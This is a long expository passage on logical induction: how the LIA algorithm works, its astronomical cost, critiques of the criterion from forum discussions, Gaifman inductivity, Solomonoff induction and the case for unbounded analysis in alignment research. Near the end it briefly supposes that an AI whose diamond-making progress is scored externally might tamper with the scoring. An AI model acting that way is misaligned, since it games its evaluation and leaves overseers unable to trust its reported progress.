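This raises the price of whatever the firm would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, while keeping all prices between 0 and 1. (Adding a number of shares to a price has no economic meaning, but it works for this purpose.) The possible price lists for two sentences form a square, and those for $m$ sentences form an $m$-dimensional cube. Brouwer's fixed point theorem states that any continuous rule that maps a cube into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The adjustment rule is continuous because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, so it leaves at least one price list unchanged.

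At those prices, any sentence the firm buys must already be priced at $1, or the rule would have raised its price. Likewise, any sentence the firm sells must already be priced at $0. Nobody can profit by buying at $1 or selling at $0, so the firm gains nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't locate the fixed point, whose prices may be irrational numbers that a computer can't write down. MarketMaker therefore searches for an approximation, going through the finite lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. The search must end because, by continuity, rational prices close enough to the fixed point meet this limit. The permitted gains are 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, so their total over all days is never more than $1.

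### Two traders and one sentence

Here is a toy case with one sentence at price $p$. Trader A demands $0.6 - p$ shares, so it buys below 60 cents and sells above. Trader B demands $2(0.3 - p)$ shares. If the firm gives A a weight of 1/2 and B a weight of 1/4, its combined order is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 - p) + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 2(0.3 - p) = 0.45 - p,$$

which vanishes at 45 cents. A then buys 0.075 weighted shares, B sells 0.075, and the firm as a whole orders nothing. The price falls halfway between the two traders' opinions because their weighted orders respond equally strongly to a change in price.

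The tolerance of $2^{-n}$ has a large effect in the first few days. On day 1 the firm may gain up to 50 cents, and any price from 0 to 96 cents keeps it within that limit. At a price of 44 cents, the firm buys 0.01 shares and gains 0.56 cents if the sentence is true. That gain is within the limit on day 7 (about 0.78 cents) but exceeds it on day 8 (about 0.39 cents).

The market learns as traders' budgets run out. Suppose that A and B keep trading on sentences of this kind and that B keeps losing. Budgeter eventually shuts B down, and the price moves to 60 cents because only A is left. In the full algorithm, copies of B with larger budgets keep trading for longer but have smaller weights. MarketMaker uses no rules of logic, and its guarantee holds even in worlds where 1 + 1 is 3. The proofs that arrive each day affect prices only through the traders, some of which search for proofs themselves,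 and through Budgeter, which uses the proofs to work out which traders have lost money.

### Why the criterion can be met

On each day, TradingFirm computes its order formulas using only earlier prices, and MarketMaker then sets that day's prices. MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gains below $1, so the firm does not exploit the market. If any polynomial-time trader exploited the market, the firm would too, so no polynomial-time trader does, and LIA is a logical inductor. LIA is computable because every step is a finite calculation.

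A program can be computable and still useless. For example, *logical induction incomplete*, a commentary on the paper, describes one that searches for proofs and assigns a probability of 1/2 to every sentence it has not settled. This program also fails the criterion, because a trader can repeatedly profit from its prices. It prices each of the ten sentences "this digit of pi is 0", "this digit of pi is 1" and so on at 50 cents, so a trader can sell all ten for $5 and pay out $1 when somebody calculates the digit. By waiting for each digit before trading on the next, the trader can make $4 each time without ever having more than $5 at risk.

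The existence of LIA proves that the criterion is consistent. It also proves that one computable reasoner can satisfy desiderata 2 to 11 together, since the criterion implies them all. The earlier trouble in combining two kinds of pattern had put this in doubt. The proof does not depend on how fast LIA runs.

### What one day would cost

MIRI described the algorithm as "computable (though inefficient)", but it would be far too slow to run even on a small example. Suppose that the firm's order on some day involves 20 sentences and that the search tries 100 possible prices for each one, both made-up numbers chosen to be small. There are $100^{20} = 10^{40}$ price lists to try. For each list, MarketMaker has to work out the firm's gain under all $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations of true and false for the 20 sentences. That makes about $10^{46}$ checks. A computer that performed $10^{18}$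 checks per second would need about $3 \times 10^{20}$ years, more than 20 billion times the age of the universe.

A grid of 100 prices is also too coarse. Even in the toy case, a price one cent off failed on day 8, and by day 30 the firm is allowed to gain at most about a billionth of a dollar. These checks don't include the work of running the traders or finding the worst plausible world for every copy.

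Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time for LIA. They call the running time "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the rational numbers, and they left both orders open. They aimed for clear theorems rather than a fast program. They expect a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days the prices take to settle, but leave the details as an open problem.

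A smarter search would presumably be faster than trying every price list, but it is unclear by how much. In the forum discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, one defender of the work, who uses logical induction in their own research, doubts that any practical algorithm will look much like it. They argue that fixed points are very hard to find when a function is known only to be continuous.

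### No computable deadline for theorems

In any logical inductor, the price of every provable sentence approaches $1, provided that the deductive process eventually announces every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a logical inductor's axioms are strong enough to describe computations, no computable function can bound how long this takes. Such a function $f$ would take a sentence $\varphi$ and a margin $\varepsilon$ and return a day after which the price of $\varphi$ stays above $1 - \varepsilon$ if $\varphi$ is provable.

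The proof assumes that $f$ is computable and uses it to decide whether an arbitrary sentence $\varphi$ is provable by running two searches in parallel. One looks for a proof of $\varphi$. The other looks for a whole number $b$ and a day after $f(\varphi, 1/b)$ on which the price of $\varphi$ is still at most $1 - 1/b$.

If $\varphi$ is provable, the first search will find a proof, and the second will never find anything because $f$ is always right about theorems. If $\varphi$ is not provable, the first search will find nothing. But the price of an unprovable sentence in a logical inductor can't approach $1, so for a large enough $b$ it stays below $1 - 1/b$ from some day on, and the second search will find a missed deadline. Exactly one search succeeds in each case, so if $f$ were computable, running both at once would decide whether $\varphi$ is provable. No algorithm can decide this for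 such axioms, so $f$ cannot be computable.

The step about unprovable sentences depends on another trader. Suppose the price of an unprovable sentence approached $1. A trader could sell one share at 50 cents or more, another at 75 cents or more, another at 87.5 cents or more, and so on. If the sentence is true, the trader loses at most 50 cents on the first share, 25 on the second, 12.5 on the third, and so on, but never more than $1 in total. If the sentence is false, it makes at least 50 cents on every share. Because nobody can prove the sentence, there are always plausible worlds in which it is false, and in those worlds the trader's winnings grow without limit.

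A commenter in *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* extends the result to sentences that nobody can prove or refute. If an algorithm could tell you how long to wait until any given sentence's price was within, say, 10 cents of its final value, you could wait that long and put the sentence on a list if its price was above 50 cents. The list would contain every provable sentence and no refutable one, and logicians have proved that no computable list does that. The commenter concludes that nobody can run logical induction for long enough to know that its probabilities are reasonably accurate.

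This is true of all sentences taken together, but it is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because ordinary proof search has the same limitation and mathematicians still prove theorems. No computable function of a theorem's statement bounds the length of its shortest proof, since anyone with such a bound could decide provability by checking every proof up to that length. The difficulty is in the task, so any method that eventually becomes sure of all theorems and of nothing unprovable will lack a computable deadline that covers every theorem. Being slow on sentences that people can settle quickly would be a fault of LIA in particular, but this result does not show whether LIA is slow on them.

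### A trillion days of bad prices

A more damaging objection applies to the criterion itself. If you change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, however badly, the resulting market is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call this closure under finite perturbations.

To see why it holds, suppose that some trader exploited the altered market. A second trader could then exploit the original one by doing nothing on the altered days and copying the first trader's orders afterwards. Those orders may depend on the altered prices, but there are only finitely many of these, so the second trader's program can contain them. The two traders' worth would differ only by what the first gained or lost on shares it traded during the altered days. This difference is bounded, so the second trader, like the first, would have unlimited winnings and limited losses. But no efficient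 trader exploits the original market, so none exploits the altered one.

A market could therefore charge $1 for "1 + 1 = 3" and nothing for "1 + 1 = 2" for a trillion days, switch to LIA's prices the next day, and still meet the definition of good reasoning. However late a date we choose, the criterion allows any behaviour before it. If we know only that a program is a logical inductor, we can't infer anything about the outputs it will produce in our lifetimes.

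A critic who posts as IAFF User 240 and gives his name as Rob makes much the same complaint. He accepts the theorems, and he objects to the criterion rather than to the algorithm's slowness. He thinks the criterion is too weak because it depends only on whether a trader's profits are unlimited, not on how soon the market closes the gap that the trader was profiting from. He compares two ways of finding where a function crosses zero. Newton's method follows the slope of the function and, under suitable conditions, converges on the answer. The other method tries all the rational numbers in an arbitrary order. It also eventually gets as close to the answer as you like, but he regards it as "just trolling you" because it satisfies the technical requirement and ignores the point of it. TradingFirm's arbitrary list of traders reminds him of the second method.

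He also gives the opposite example. Suppose someone modified LIA to stop admitting new traders once it had reached some astronomically large number. The modified program would no longer meet the criterion, but nobody alive today would ever see a difference in its output. Whether a program meets the criterion therefore doesn't determine how useful it is over any period that people could observe.

### How far the replies reach

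One reply is from Vadim, who had written a related paper on forecasting. He points out that results about the limit are normal in theoretical computer science and that LIA was meant as an existence proof. He adds that the comparison with listing rational numbers is unfair, because listing them trivially converges, whereas showing that a market could meet the criterion at all took real work. These points defend the paper as mathematics, but they don't answer the objection, which is about what someone can conclude from the fact that a reasoner meets the criterion. Vadim himself agrees that the criterion is, in a relevant sense, too weak on its own.

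Another reply is that no market could meet the obvious stronger criterion, which requires a day after which no trader can make a substantial profit. A trader's program can contain facts that are hard to compute. Consider the thousand sentences that give the possible values of three neighbouring digits very far along in pi. If nothing favours any of them, a sensible market will price each at about a tenth of a cent. Some trader's program happens to contain the right answer, and that trader will multiply its money by a thousand. There are always more digits, so this can happen after any given day. The critic accepts that the stronger criterion can't be met but takes this as a sign that the framework describes the problem at the wrong level of detail.

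 The most useful reply is about LIA in particular, so it does not carry over to other logical inductors. Nobody can promise when a trader will stop winning, but one can limit how much it will ever win, and a commenter in the thread notes that LIA does this. The limit follows from the figures above. The firm never gains more than $1, and its other members can never drag it down by more than $2, so trader number $k$ with budget $b$ can contribute at most $3 to the firm's total. Its orders count for only $2^{-k-b}$ of their full size, so at full size its winnings stay below

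$$3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$$

dollars. Altering the prices on finitely many days can break this limit, so it does tell LIA apart from a market that misbehaves for a trillion days first.

How strict the limit is depends on a trader's place in the list. The trader that profited from the 15-cent gap between $A$ and "not not $A$" would have made $22,500 in a million days. It never risks anything, so a budget of $1 is enough. If it is among the first 11 traders on the list, the limit rules out a profit that large. If it is twelfth, the limit is $24,576, which allows a million days of mispricing.

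The limit is more impressive for a trader that reinvests. Suppose trader number $k$ starts with $1 when the firm admits it, never risks more than it has, and doubles its money every time the market makes a certain kind of serious mistake. A budget of $2 is enough for this trader, so the limit allows at most $k + 3$ doublings. This resembles the guarantee for Solomonoff induction, where a program of $k$ bits limits the predictor to $k$ bad predictions. But $k$ is now a position in a list. If the list runs through programs in order of length, a program of 100 bits comes at around position $10^{30}$, and the firm doesn't admit that trader until around day $10^{30}$.

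Vadim's remedy is to weight traders by simplicity, so that a program of $\ell$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. The number of doublings would then depend on $\ell$, as it does for Solomonoff induction. He expects simple patterns to matter more than complex ones, and notes that people also take longer to notice complex patterns. This would be an improvement, but it would still limit only how many mistakes occur, not when they occur. The critic agrees that a good order of traders might lead to a good algorithm, but he thinks the order would then explain most of the success, and the criterion little of it, because the criterion doesn't depend on the order.

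Vadim points out that the firm can also stop after the first $N$ traders, and the market is still protected against those $N$. For example, protecting against a single trader is enough to bring the prices in one efficiently listed series of theorems to within a chosen margin of $1. Simpler traders also take less computation to run. However, MarketMaker still has to find a fixed point every day, and that search accounted for most of the astronomical amount of computation in the illustration. The paper's theorems also assume protection against every polynomial-time trader, so anyone who shortens the list must recheck which ones still hold. Cryptographers have dealt with a similar gap between guarantees in the limit and practice through concrete security, which states guarantees for specific amounts of computation.

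The critic allows that the criterion might serve as a sanity check that a good method should pass. He also says it is possible, without claiming that it is likely, that a good or fast method has to accept failures the criterion forbids. If "fast" means polynomial time, the criterion as Garrabrant and colleagues state it rules out every fast method, because polynomial-time traders can exploit any market whose prices they can compute. A fast method could pass only a version with weaker traders, and the value of passing would depend on which traders were chosen.

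## How precision exposes conflicts and errors in the intuition

A vague idea of good reasoning is hard to refute because its supporters can always reply that a counterexample isn't what they meant. They can't give that reply when the definition is exact. When an exact definition gives a bad result, or no reasoner could satisfy it, people can look for the clause responsible, often without running any algorithm.

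### Learning from every example

Suppose a reasoner checks that 4, 6, 8 and so on are each the sum of two primes and never finds an exception. Gaifman inductivity, number 13 on the list of desiderata, requires her confidence in Goldbach's conjecture to approach certainty as the cases she has checked approach all cases. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed the condition in 1964, and it sounds like common sense about learning from examples. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no reasoner can satisfy it while also being computably approximable and coherent in the limit. According to *Inductive Coherence* (2016), having those last two properties means having an algorithm that keeps revising its probability for each sentence so that the probabilities converge to coherent limits.

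The conflict arises because a coherent reasoner is certain of every theorem. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a calculation proves each of its cases, so in the limit she is certain of every case, and Gaifman inductivity makes her certain of the conjecture too. The same holds for every true $\Pi_1$ statement (one of the form "every x passes this test", where a computer can perform the test).

A $\Pi_2$ statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that x and y pass this test". For example, the twin prime conjecture says that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. As *Arithmetical hierarchy* explains, searching can't settle such a statement either way, though each y found for another x might make us a little more confident. If the statement is true, a calculation proves each case separately, so our reasoner becomes certain of the whole statement as well.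 She also becomes certain of every true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z, x, y and z pass this test", because each case follows from a true $\Pi_1$ statement that she already believes. The same reasoning applies to statements with more alternations of "for every" and "there is", so she ends up certain of every truth of arithmetic.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that this reasoner's probabilities must be exactly 1 for the true sentences of arithmetic and 0 for the false ones. But Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no formula in the language of arithmetic defines the set of true sentences. Formulas in that language can define anything that a computer can approximate in the limit, so no computer can approximate the reasoner's probabilities, even in the limit.

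### A true statement with probability zero

An obvious weaker requirement is inductivity for $\Pi_1$ statements only, which blocks the climb. Demski found this attractive partly because "these axioms never lead to a contradiction" is a $\Pi_1$ statement, so a reasoner would come to trust any consistent axioms she started with. However, a result that he and Sawin wrote up after a MIRI workshop in July 2013 shows that the weaker requirement has a serious drawback, even for a reasoner who obeys only a small part of the laws of probability.

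One proof uses only two of those laws. She must be at least as confident of $B$ as of $A$ whenever $A$ provably implies $B$, and her probabilities for a sentence and its negation must not add up to more than 1. Assume also that an algorithm computes her probabilities day by day, that they converge, and that she becomes certain of every true $\Pi_1$ statement. Gödel's method, which produced the 50-cent sentence, also produces a sentence $\theta$ that is true exactly when, for every positive margin and every day, there is a later day on which her probability for $\theta$ is below that margin. This form makes $\theta$ a $\Pi_2$ statement.

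Suppose that $\theta$ is false. Then there are numbers $k$ and $N$ such that her probability for $\theta$ never falls below $1/k$ after day $N$. This is a true $\Pi_1$ statement, because anyone can check it one day at a time, so she becomes certain of it. Since it implies that $\theta$ is false, she also becomes certain of that, and her probability for $\theta$ goes to 0. This contradicts the assumption that it never falls below $1/k$ after day $N$. So $\theta$ must be true, which means that her probability for it does go to 0.

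She therefore ends up with no confidence in a true statement that her axioms, if true, can never refute. This violates non-dogmatism. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014) makes the slightly weaker claim that some short true $\Pi_2$ statements get "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities", but the argument about $\theta$ gives a limiting probability of exactly zero.

Logical induction keeps non-dogmatism and gives up Gaifman inductivity. Building $\theta$ for a logical inductor's prices shows what is lost. If $\theta$ were true, its price would go to 0 even though it is consistent with the axioms, which is impossible for a logical inductor. So $\theta$ is false, and after some day its price never falls below some fixed $1/k$. The inductor can confirm this every day forever without becoming certain of it, because if it did, the price of $\theta$ would go to 0.

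This drawback seems tolerable once we see where the intuition comes from. Mercier and colleagues show that Gaifman's condition follows if "every x" ranges over only 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is how most people picture the whole numbers. But the usual axioms can't rule out further, infinitely large "numbers", and a counterexample to an unprovable generalization could always be among those. Hutter and his coauthors kept Gaifman's condition in their uncomputable 2013 proposal, which Hutter defends as a description of how well someone could learn if she never made a mistake about mathematics.

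Mercier and colleagues prove that coherent probabilities over arithmetic can be computable in the limit but never computable outright. They doubt that approximation in the limit is worth much, writing that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". Statisticians also rely on results about the limit, but they usually know how fast their estimates converge, and nobody has a comparable rate for these probabilities.

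### The box that solves the halting problem

Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a weighted mixture of all programs, is a consistent definition, but critics object that sensible people wouldn't reason that way. Goertzel (2005), in *RE*, quotes and answers a thought experiment by the computer engineer Wei Dai. In it, aliens offer to sell us black boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one question an hour about whether a given program ever stops. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistakes. Many people are ready to believe the aliens, but the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from fraud uses Solomonoff induction. It insists that such boxes have zero probability and that the sample has been right by pure chance.

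The hypothesis that the box will always be right gets zero probability because the mixture contains only programs, and no program answers every halting question correctly. Updating on evidence can't raise a probability from zero. Dai considered letting the programs consult a halting oracle, but then the guard could never believe in a more powerful oracle. He had also tried weighting hypotheses by the length of their descriptions in formal set theory, but that still gives zero probability to a device that decides every statement of set theory. Such a device seems very unlikely but not impossible.

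Goertzel replied that a finite mind could never tell from evidence whether something is "uncomputable" or only "uncomputable with my resources", so a correct account of induction must give the two the same probability. By that standard Solomonoff's definition is still wrong, because it gives the first zero probability but not the second. Goertzel wanted a different account, based on the evidence that a particular mind has met.

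*Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009) returned to the problem, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, defended the definition itself. In his view, Solomonoff induction aims to predict about as well as any computable predictor, without assuming that the universe is computable. If a person's reasoning is computable, the mixture already includes it, whatever it is about.

Dai's own story supports him more than one might expect. Suppose the scientists ask the box whether each of a million programs halts, in a fixed order. A program can reproduce all the answers if it is given the number that halt, which takes 20 bits to write down. It runs the million programs in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. By the bound for Solomonoff induction, the guard will give the box's actual answer a probability of one half or less at most 20 times in a million,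 plus a constant for the rest of the program. So the guard predicts the box very well while being certain that it is not what the aliens claim.

Dai agreed that a computable person couldn't beat Solomonoff induction in a pure prediction game, but he thought the same might not be true of betting. He first imagined an opponent with uncomputable powers who always picks the bit to which the Solomonoff predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor then guesses wrong every time, while the rule "always guess 0" is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky answered that the predictor's probabilities would approach 50%, so if we score its probabilities instead of its guesses, it falls only a fixed amount behind any computable rival.

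Dai's next example has no opponent. The data are runs of 1s separated by single 0s, and the lengths of the runs are busy beaver numbers, which grow faster than any computable function. In each round a player can bet on 0, which pays $1 if the next bit is a 0, or on 1, which always pays $2^{-100}$ dollars. Dai argues that a person can prove that always betting on 1 is better than always betting on 0, because the 0s are so rare. But the Solomonoff bettor keeps betting on 0 in rounds that have a short description, such as the one where the current run reaches twice the length of the last. Each of these mistakes costs almost nothing, but the bettor never stops making them, so its total loss grows without limit.

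Yudkowsky's defence works well if the definition is meant to specify how to predict, but less well if it is meant to specify what to believe or how to bet. In the same discussion, Demski wanted a method that could explicitly recognise a halting oracle, given enough evidence. Logical induction can do this because its hypotheses are sentences, such as "For every program, the box outputs yes if and only if the program halts." Correct answers from the box never refute that sentence, so its probability stays above zero.

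Dai also had a more general argument against the intuition behind all these definitions. For any exactly defined prior $P$, let $x$ be the first object to which $P$ gives a probability below some extremely small number that is easy to describe. This definition is itself a short description of $x$, so a prior that favours everything with a short description should have given $x$ a much higher probability. Demski questioned whether length of description should be the only factor. Dai then argued, without that assumption, that for any definable prior we can define another that it fails to match even up to a constant factor. If he is right, nobody can exactly define a prior that is open to every describable possibility.

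### A market that already has the answers

The logical induction criterion is easier to meet than it looks because it applies to a market and one particular deductive process. Suppose a database publishes the decimal digits of pi one by one, and the sentences are claims such as "entry 2 is even". A program could contain its own copy of the method for computing pi, simulate the database, and run the paper's algorithm on the simulation. It would be a logical inductor on the real database without ever looking at it.

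If the same program is connected to a database of the digits of *e*, it still prices "entry 2 is even" at close to $1 forever, because it was built to match the digits of pi and never learned from the first database. The second decimal digit of pi is 4, but that of *e* is 1. Once the database has published that 1, a trader can sell one share a day with no risk.

In a forum discussion of an introductory guide to logical induction, one commenter called the paper's focus on a single deductive process a mistake. The commenter proposed a stricter, universal criterion, under which a rule for turning the proofs so far into today's prices must produce a logical inductor on every deductive process. The pi program fails this test. The paper's algorithm already passes, because the existence theorem covers every deductive process and the algorithm uses only the proofs that have already arrived.

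As was correctly claimed in the discussion, a market that charged a logical inductor's final prices from the first day would fail the criterion. The pi database shows why. Suppose a market knows every digit in advance and prices each claim at $1 or $0. For any entry that the database hasn't published yet, either the share in "even" or the share in "not even" is free. A trader can take more of these free shares every day, always in an entry that is still unpublished. The shares never pay out, but the criterion counts possible gains, so the trader exploits the market even though its prices are all correct.

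The commenter who proposed the universal version found this puzzling but far from a decisive objection, and mentioned a weaker criterion that accepts such fixed prices. The commenter added that any pricing rule that meets the weaker criterion on every deductive process also meets the original one. If so, the choice between the two hardly matters once we require universality. But the proof is unpublished, and the commenter was recalling it from memory and warned that it might need further assumptions.

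There is some reason to expect a result like this, because a gain that is merely possible under one deductive process can become real under another. The second process publishes the same proofs up to that day and then confirms the world in which the trader wins. But this isn't a proof, because exploitation requires unlimited gains under a single process, and the argument only gives a larger gain under each new process. The universal version still allows a trillion days of bad prices, as long as the rule follows the paper's algorithm afterwards.

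### Changing one's mind without new evidence

Lopez-Wild (2024), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, sets out two norms that most Bayesians accept. A person's degrees of belief should be probabilities, and when she learns that $A$ is true, her new probability for $B$ should be the old conditional probability:

$$P_{\text{new}}(B) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A \text{ and } B)}{P_{\text{old}}(A)}$$

Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* (2020) takes its title from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and argues that rational people need not always change their beliefs in this way.

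The usual defence of the second norm is a Dutch book spread over two days. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50% chance that tomorrow morning will be cloudy, and a 60% chance of rain if it is. She plans to lower her probability of rain to 50% if she sees clouds. Today a bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. It costs 60 cents, which he will refund if the morning is clear. He also sells her a 5-cent ticket that pays 10 cents if the morning is cloudy. If it is cloudy, he buys back the rain ticket for 50 cents, so she loses 10 cents on that ticket and gains 5 on the other. If it is clear, she gets her 60 cents back but loses the 5 cents she paid for the second ticket. She loses 5 cents in both cases.

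The bookmaker has to know her plan in advance. If she might equally well have raised her probability to 70%, he could have lost money by buying the ticket back. The argument therefore counts against announcing a policy that departs from Bayes' rule, but not against changing one's mind in a way nobody could have predicted. When people change their minds by thinking, the change is often unpredictable, because they can't know the result before they have done the thinking.

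Logical induction gives Demski a worked-out example. In the toy market with two traders, the price of the sentence rose from 45 to 60 cents because one trader had run out of money after losing on other sentences, not because a proof about that sentence had arrived. The criterion still limits such changes. If an efficient trader could repeatedly predict that a price was about to rise by at least 5 cents, it could exploit the market by buying before each rise and selling afterwards. The criterion rules this out, so in the long run, price changes of that size can't follow a pattern that an efficient trader could use. Bayes' rule also remains available, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor that conditions on a new axiom is still a logical inductor once the deductive process includes that axiom.

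A Bayesian can reply that thinking is a kind of observation. In the toy market, the reasoner learned that one of the traders had been forecasting badly. If the reasoner was 11/6 times as likely to learn this with the sentence true as with it false, Bayes' rule raises a probability of 45% to exactly 60%. But we got the figure 11/6 by working backwards from the change. If we may always add a suitable event after the fact, almost any change satisfies Bayes' rule. The reply also doesn't help with theorems, because any coherent prior gives them probability 1 from the start.

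A Bayesian could also keep the rule and drop the assumption that the reasoner knows all of logic. Mercier and colleagues suggest spreading probability over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may contradict each other. They would require only that someone who has learned both $A$ and "$A$ implies $B$" can conclude $B$. Finding a proof would then be ordinary learning. They offer this as a direction for research, and it leaves open how to spread the probability, which is much the same problem that logical induction addresses.

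A more traditional Bayesian can say that the rule was always meant for ideal reasoners, and that a logical inductor departs from it only because it hasn't finished thinking. Demski is interested in reasoners who never finish, so the two sides may partly be using "rational" for different ideals. His point about the bookmaker doesn't depend on logical induction. The example of logical induction adds less support, because a criterion this lenient about early mistakes would also allow many bad ways of changing one's mind.

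## The case for solving a problem with unlimited computing first

MIRI's researchers, who wanted machines smarter than people to be safe, regularly studied programs that nobody could run. For years they chose problems by asking what they would still be unable to do with unlimited computing power. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein) put logical uncertainty on the institute's research agenda, alongside decision theory and realistic models of the world.

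An unbounded solution is a fully specified procedure that would solve a problem given unlimited computing power. *MIRI's Approach* (Soares, 2015) argues that someone who can't say how to program even a computer the size of Jupiter to do a task is probably missing a concept, which faster hardware won't supply. Soares therefore divides the open problems of AI into those that people could already solve by brute force, which still need a practical method, and those that nobody could solve even by brute force. MIRI worked on the second kind.

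Any program that works on a laptop also works on a computer with unlimited power, so a problem that can't be solved with unlimited computing has no practical solution either. The case for starting with unlimited computing also relies on a less certain claim, that if nobody can *state* a solution of this kind, it is a sign that nobody is ready to find a practical one.

### Chess in 1836, 1950 and 1997

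The standard illustration is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that appeared to play the game. He argued, correctly, that it concealed a human player, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that Charles Babbage's calculating engine could do arithmetic with gears because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position and the opponent is free to choose his reply.

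Poe was right that the huge number of ways a game can continue makes the problem difficult, but wrong that it makes the problem impossible. In a 1950 paper, Claude Shannon described a procedure that deals with this difficulty. It lists every legal move, every legal reply and so on until each line of play ends, and marks each final position as a win, draw or loss for White. Then it works backwards. A position with White to move has the value of the best position she can move to, and a position with Black to move has the value of the one that is worst for White. The opponent's free choice is no longer an obstacle, because the procedure includes a reply to every move he might make. The list is finite if a game counts as a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A game can have at most 30 captures and 96 pawn moves, so under this rule it can't last longer than about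 6,350 moves a side.

Nobody could run this procedure. Shannon estimated that a typical game has about $10^{120}$ possible continuations. A computer that checked $10^{18}$ of them per second would need about $3 \times 10^{94}$ years. So he also described practical programs that look a few moves ahead and then judge the position, for example by counting pieces. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. Programmers needed further ideas to get there, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. Soares credits Shannon's exhaustive search with concepts such as the tree of possible games and the method of working back through it, not with these later ideas. He thinks that someone with only Poe's understanding couldn't have begun the work.

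The actual history is a little more complicated. Babbage wrote in 1864 that a machine could play any game of skill, long before there was a general theory of computation. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo exhibited a machine that could win with a king and rook against a lone king. It followed a few fixed rules and did no search, so people could build a working player for a small part of chess without a solution for the whole game. Chess is also an unusually favourable example for the argument, because its rules define exactly what counts as winning.

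### Solutions that leave out the problem

Proponents of unbounded analysis, the study of programs that would need impossibly large computers, warn that assuming unlimited computing can easily remove the difficulty they want to study. Their example is an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. With unlimited computing, the agent could simulate the successor exactly and see everything it would ever do before deciding whether to build it. This doesn't help with the original problem, which was how to trust a successor whose actions the agent can't foresee in detail. The simulation also requires the agent to be larger than its successor, although the usual reason to build a successor is to get something more capable.

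The proposed remedy is to turn the complaint into a new requirement that the agent approve its successor on general grounds, without knowing each of the successor's actions. MIRI's researchers found that they didn't know how to meet this requirement even for agents that could search for proofs without any time limit. They took this as evidence of a real gap in their understanding, though they allowed that some of the trouble might come from using formal logic.

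Logical uncertainty is especially easy to assume away by allowing unlimited computing, because a reasoner with unlimited time for each question can calculate any digit of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues preserved the problem by requiring their algorithm to publish prices every day, before most of the proofs are available. The algorithm may still take an extremely long time to compute each day's prices.

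Another mistake is to hide the difficulty in an undefined term. Suppose a paper defines the ideal chess program as the one that always chooses the move $m$ with the greatest goodness, $G(m)$, and proves theorems about $G$. The paper would look exact, but a programmer who tried to implement the program would get stuck. She could write the code that displays the board and use random numbers as placeholders for $G$, but she would not know what to replace them with.

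A theorist could make the same mistake with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent. AIXI predicts its future rewards by a method like Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The definition places the agent outside the world it acts on, so it cannot describe an agent that drops an anvil on its own head. A theorist could add a term for "the value of whatever the action does to the agent's own hardware", but if nobody can say how to compute that term on a computer of any size, the result is no longer an unbounded solution. Proponents suggest that a paper that was too easy to write may contain this mistake, and the same warning sign applies to the simulated successor.

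Proponents of the method also accept that it is pointless where working code exists and nobody is confused. Engineers have already built self-driving cars, so they would learn little from a procedure that uses unlimited computing to steer a car across a perfect plane. The method is meant for problems where people lack the basic concepts, but people often disagree about whether a problem is of that kind. Someone who thinks current AI methods need only a few adjustments will see no confusion to clear up.

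### Training without a definition

Image recognition looks like a counterexample to the argument for starting with unlimited computing. In 2015 nobody could write down rules for recognising a cat in a photograph, even assuming unlimited computing power, yet neural networks trained on labelled pictures could recognise cats.

Soares's idea of brute force includes searching for a program, so it can cover recognizing cats in pictures without anyone having to define "cat". Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. With enough computing, we could treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that don't match what it has done so far, and give the answers that the remaining programs predict will score best. In a footnote, Soares describes deep learning as a powerful tool for such problems, which people could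 already solve by brute force but not with a reasonable amount of computing.

The answer saves the argument by making it much weaker. On this reading, researchers need only a way to score answers before they start, not the understanding Shannon had of chess. So the argument is strong mainly for problems where nobody can write down how to score an answer. Soares's example is a computer meant to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. If a person or device scored its progress, the best plan might be to tamper with the scoring. The computer has to count the diamond in its own model of the world instead, and it must still be able to do this after the model changes to show that atoms consist of smaller particles. In 2015 nobody knew how to write such a program for any computer, however powerful.

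Logical uncertainty falls between the cat and diamond examples. If a system gives a probability to a sentence and somebody later proves or refutes it, we can score the probability, for instance by its squared distance from 1 or 0. Researchers could therefore train a system to give sensible probabilities for digits of pi without defining good reasoning. But a sentence that nobody ever settles never produces a score, so training is least able to replace a definition there. The theorems about logical inductors do cover such sentences. For example, they show that the probability a logical inductor gives a sentence can't approach zero unless the sentence can be disproved.

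Some readers of *MIRI's Approach* thought assuming unlimited computing leads researchers to ask the wrong questions. One pointed out that an AIXI-like agent can describe everything at the most detailed level, so its designers have to ask what "diamond" means if the true description contains no carbon atoms. A limited agent would keep several models, some coarse and some fine, and switch between them as needed. Its designers would have to make sure the models fit together, but they would never have to ask what "diamond" means in a single true model.

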